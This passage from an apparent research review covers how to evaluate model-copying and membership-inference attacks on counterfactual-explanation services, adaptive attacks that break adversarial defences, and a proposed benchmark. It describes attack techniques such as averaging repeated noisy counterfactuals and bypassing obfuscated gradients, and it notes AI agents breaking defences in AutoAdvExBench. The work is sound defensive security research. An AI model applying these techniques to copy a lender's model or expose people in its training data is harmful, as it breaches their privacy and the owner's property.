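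The number of queries can also be misleading. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish the query budget, the most queries an attacker may send, from the number the attack needs. An attack with a budget of 1,000 queries may have reached its final fidelity after 200. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend plotting fidelity against queries and comparing how many queries each attack needs to reach the same fidelity. They also want researchers to say what counts as a query, because the service may run its model hundreds of times to answer one request for an explanation.

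Even with these figures, few published attacks can be compared. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted 47 papers on copying image classifiers by what the attacker knew about the training data, the target's design and its outputs. Of the 24 possible combinations, a quarter had no papers and none had more than 11. A difference in results between attacks from different combinations may come from the attacker's knowledge rather than the method.

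### Measuring membership inference

Researchers usually test membership attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, so that guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Consider an attack on 10,000 of each that identifies 100 members with certainty, perhaps because their records are unusual, and guesses about everyone else. It classifies 10,050 of the 20,000 people correctly, an accuracy of 50.25%, and its AUC is 0.505. Both figures are close to the results of guessing, even though the attacker knows for certain that 100 people were in the training data.

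The problem is visible in the share of members the attack finds at a low false-positive rate. If the attack may wrongly flag 0.1% of non-members, it finds the 100 exposed members and about 10 more by luck. That is 1.1% of members, eleven times as many as guessing would find. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it finds about 2%, only twice as many as guessing, which makes the problem harder to see.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for measuring attacks at low false-positive rates. They tested an existing attack that infers membership from a low loss, and it was 60% accurate on a CIFAR-10 model. Of the 1% of images that it ranked as most likely to be members, only 48% were. All its high-confidence correct predictions were of non-members, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found no members. Reporting results at low false-positive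 rates has since become the convention, which *LeakBoost* (2026) follows. XposedMIA's accuracy of 50.6% on Adult with NICE therefore doesn't show that everyone in that dataset was safe.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this measure depends on a single person if the test includes only 1,000 non-members. It also describes a whole population, so it can miss a leak that affects one person. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, imagine a "defence" that publishes whether one named person was in the training data and nothing about anyone else. With 10,000 members, this raises the share of members found by at most 0.01 percentage points, so the defence passes the test while giving that person no privacy. They recommend planting unusual records in the training data and measuring how well the attack finds them. When they did this for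 five privacy defences, with attacks adapted to each one, the leakage was about ten times what the usual tests had shown.

Results for individuals are also unstable. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) repeated a leading attack while varying how the models were trained, and the sets of records flagged at extremely low false-positive rates overlapped by an average of only 2.5%. A single run is therefore weak evidence of which people are generally at risk, but an attacker only needs to succeed against the one model that the lender uses. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, found that the common practice of drawing all the shadow models' training sets from one fixed pool of records overstates leakage.

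Testing an attack on equal numbers of members and non-members can also overstate how well it works. The best distance attack on HELOC found 5.13% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If half the candidates are members, 84% of the people it flags are members. If only one candidate in ten is a member, the figure falls to 36%. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) describes shares of 10% or less as realistic, and notes that at those shares attackers must miss most members to be right about most of the people they flag.

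### How much the explanation adds

An attack that uses counterfactuals might have worked without them. Oksuz and colleagues define the extra leakage due to an explanation as

$$\Delta = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q),$$

where $M$ is the success of attack $A$, $o$ is the model's ordinary output, $e$ is the explanation, $K$ is what the attacker already knows and $Q$ is the query budget. For copying, $M$ could be fidelity. For membership inference it could be the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Everything except $e$ has to stay the same.

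Many published comparisons don't meet this condition. A new attack often uses a different surrogate, better-chosen queries or more background data as well as the explanation, and any of these could account for the improvement. The membership attack by Liu and colleagues, for instance, did well even without its heat maps. Oksuz and colleagues cite a cleaner comparison, in which surrogates of the same design were trained either on predictions alone or on predictions and heat maps together. The heat maps made the surrogates between 1.25 and 9.25 percentage points more accurate, depending on the dataset.

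Researchers can compare attacks with and without counterfactuals at the same number of requests or the same number of labelled points, and the right choice isn't always obvious. A competitor who sends 100 applications to the lender gets 100 labelled points without counterfactuals and 200 with them, because each counterfactual adds one. Researchers should fix the number of requests to measure what the lender loses by offering counterfactuals, and the number of labelled points to test whether points near the boundary improve a surrogate more than ordinary points do.

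The distance attack is also difficult to evaluate because it cannot be run without a distance. The fair comparison is with an attacker who sees only decisions and estimates the distance by altering the record until the decision changes. This takes many queries, so much of the counterfactual's benefit to an attacker may be that it reduces the number of queries needed.

The measure can also be misleading about a defence. Suppose a copy of an ordinary model has a fidelity of 80% without counterfactuals and 92% with them, while a copy of a robust model has 86% and 94%. The extra leakage has fallen from 12 points to 8, but the robust model is easier to copy with or without counterfactuals. Researchers need to report both fidelities as well as the difference.

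Oksuz and colleagues list ten things that every study of such attacks should report:

1. what the attack threatens and exactly what it produces;
2. what the attacker knows about the model, kept separate from what the service returns;
3. which explanation the attacker uses and how the attacker gets it;
4. whether the caller, the data subject and the adversary are the same person;
5. what other data the attacker has, and how closely it matches the training data;
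6. the number of requests and, where it matters, the number of times the service runs its model;
7. the result of the same attack without the explanation;
8. measures suited to the attack, such as fidelity at each number of queries;
9. how results vary between records, kinds of model and kinds of data;
10. which defences the study tested, and which sources of information they leave open.

The seventh rule makes it possible to calculate the extra leakage. The list has no rule requiring repeated training runs, which the unstable membership results suggest are necessary. It also has no rule for how hard an attacker should try to beat a defence, a question that took researchers studying adversarial examples years to answer.

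### What tests of adversarial defences taught

Many defences after defensive distillation also did little more than hide their gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, wrong, random or too extreme to use. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that didn't depend on hidden gradients.

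The attacks were fairly simple. Where a defence cleaned the input with a step that had no useful gradient, Athalye and colleagues ran the step as usual but calculated the gradient as if it had left the input unchanged. Where a defence made random choices, they drew those choices $n$ times, as $r_1$ to $r_n$, and followed the average of the resulting gradients:

$$\frac{\nabla f(x; r_1) + \cdots + \nabla f(x; r_n)}{n}.$$

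They also listed warning signs of hidden gradients. One is that an attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access. The attacker with full access could always ignore it, so their attack must not be working properly. Another is that an attack with no limit on the size of its changes still fails on some inputs. These signs are useful but not conclusive, because a defence that adds noise can hide its gradients without showing these signs, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

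By 2020, researchers tested nearly all new defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and the researchers who proposed the defences had often reused an attack that was adaptive for an earlier defence without redesigning it for their own.

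Researchers currently report accuracy under attack alongside accuracy on clean inputs, usually using AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a response to the problem that a single attack's results depend on its settings. But a fixed set can't adapt. According to *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), AutoAttack greatly overrates defences that add dummy classes to the model. It counts a dummy class as a wrong answer and stops, even though it has not defeated the defence.

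Earlier tests of attacks prepared on a surrogate model had a similar gap, because they used only undefended surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine such attacks on 181 models and found that attackers do better against a defended model if their surrogate is defended too. Testing with only undefended surrogates can therefore understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judge in *Position* that many tests of defences still lack rigour.

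AI can now do some of the expert work of adapting an attack to a defence. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), AI agents broke 87% of a set of exercise-style defences and 37% of defences from real research. The agents used 2025 models, so the figures are probably higher now.

Privacy researchers repeated the early mistakes. MemGuard's developers reported that attacks on their defended models were 50.1% and 50.3% accurate on two datasets. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, reached 69.1% and 74.2%. On the second dataset, Texas-100, they needed only to guess that a record was a member of the training set whenever the model classified it correctly. MemGuard changes the model's scores but not its decisions, so this rule works equally well with or without it.

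Song and Mittal also tested a defence that trains the classifier to mislead a membership attack. It protected no better than stopping ordinary training early, when the model was about as accurate as the defended one. They conclude that the attacker should be allowed to adapt to the defence by training the shadow models with the same defence as the target.

### Adaptive attacks on a counterfactual service

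How an attacker should adapt to a defence that adds noise to counterfactuals depends on how the lender generates the noise. If the lender adds fresh noise to each counterfactual, the attacker can send the same record repeatedly and average the answers. With noise of 0.1 in each feature, 25 requests reduce the typical error to 0.02. The lender could store and reuse its first answer, but the attacker could then change the record by 0.001 each time to get new noise. A test that allows only one request per record would miss this weakness.

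Averaging repeated counterfactuals doesn't remove noise that was added while training the explainer, as in the private generator of Ezzeddine and colleagues. The lender drew that noise once, so a repeated request can return the same distorted counterfactual. The attacker can instead ignore the counterfactuals and use the decisions, which are still accurate. Oksuz and colleagues point out that an attacker can also compute explanations on a surrogate model, which removing or distorting the official explanations doesn't prevent.

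One warning sign from work on adversarial examples also applies here. An attacker with counterfactuals should never do worse than one without them, because the attacker can ignore them. In the experiment on California Housing, fidelity reached 75% without counterfactuals but only 68% with private ones, because the private counterfactuals misled the surrogate that relied on them. An attacker who noticed this would discard them and reach 75% again, so the defence should be credited only with reducing fidelity to 75%.

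A fair test of adversarial training would include the clamping attack, follow-up queries that locate the boundary between an applicant and the counterfactual, and an attack that uses only the classifier's decisions. It would score the defence against whichever attack works best.

### A direct test of the main question

Nobody has yet run all the relevant attacks on both ordinary and defended models that provide counterfactuals. Oksuz and colleagues propose a benchmark that would do part of this. It would compare services that return labels, scores, heat maps or counterfactuals, with attackers given the same knowledge in each case. To test adversarial defences, researchers would also have to compare ordinary models with defended ones.

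For each dataset, researchers could train an ordinary network, three adversarially trained networks with increasing budgets and three differentially private ones with decreasing $\varepsilon$. They would test each network through three interfaces, which return the decision alone, the decision with scores, or the decision with a counterfactual. Attackers would have the same request limits at each interface, for example 50, 200, 1,000 and 5,000. With ten training runs per setting, each dataset would require 70 networks and 840 copying experiments per attack method, which is manageable for small tabular networks. Membership inference would require more models. Aerni and colleagues, for example, used 64 shadow models for one evaluation.

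An evaluation should include at least one dataset with hundreds of features, since the distance attack had almost no success on Adult, which has fewer. The explainer must not use training records, because the private model's guarantee wouldn't cover records the explainer uses directly.

| Attack | What to run | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The strongest surrogate attack at each interface | Fidelity for accepted and refused people, fidelity on uniform inputs, queries needed to reach 95% |
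| Membership inference | Distance and score attacks, with shadow models that have the same defence | Share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate, and share of planted unusual records found |
| Gaming by a customer | A search for the smallest false change that gets a loan | Share of people who would not repay but succeed within a set distance |
| Poisoning by a contributor | Planted records with the label "refuse" | Rise in the cost of recourse for each number of planted records |
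| Rigging by the owner | Rigged training combined with each defence | Gap between the costs that an audit finds and the true closest counterfactuals |

The interface matters less for the last two, because a contributor acts before the service opens and an owner already has full access.

The researchers would have to report each defence's side effects, including changes in accuracy on unaltered records, in how much people must change to obtain recourse, and in the share of people for whom the search fails. A service that rarely finds a counterfactual will look secure because attackers get little information from it, so fidelity is comparable only between services that return counterfactuals about equally often. The researchers should also report accuracy under attack to confirm that the adversarial training worked.

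A defended model may leak less only because it has learned less. To check for this, the researchers could follow Song and Mittal and compare each defended model with an ordinary network whose training was stopped early at the same accuracy. Aerni and colleagues add that a comparison with differential privacy should use a well-tuned version that is about as accurate as the other defence, even if its formal guarantee is then too weak to mean much. In their tests, such a version protected better than all five other defences.

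The researchers could also train some networks to be *less* robust than ordinary ones. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) did this for face recognition in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*. Their attacker had full access to the model and tried to reconstruct faces from the training data. Reversing adversarial training cut the attack's success from 84% to 6.5%. Models with existing privacy defences also tended to leak less when they were less robust. This attack uses no counterfactuals and differs from membership inference, but the results suggest that robustness itself can cause leakage. If the same is true here, leakage should rise steadily from the least to the most robust network.

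Two results together would support the view that adversarial defences carry over. First, the best attack would copy adversarially trained networks less faithfully than equally accurate ordinary ones, with the largest drop in fidelity at large training budgets and at the counterfactual interface. Second, the share of training-set members that attackers identify would not rise. A fall in gaming alone would not be enough, because the critic already accepts that adversarial training can prevent it.

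The critic's view would gain support if adversarial training improved accuracy under attack and reduced gaming but left copying and membership inference at least as successful as before. Results that varied by attack or dataset would also partly support the critic's view, because a lender would then have to test the defence on its own model before relying on it.

The differentially private networks test part of the case for protecting the explanation itself. Supporters of this view expect these networks to reveal fewer members of the training set through counterfactuals, but to be about as easy to copy as ordinary networks of the same accuracy. Testing the rest of the case would require a fourth interface that alters or restricts counterfactuals before releasing them. The results would support this view if the interface made copying almost as hard as it is with decisions alone, even for an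 attacker who averages answers, and if refused applicants could still use the advice with little extra effort. They would count against it if the advice became useless before copying became harder, whatever the results for membership inference.
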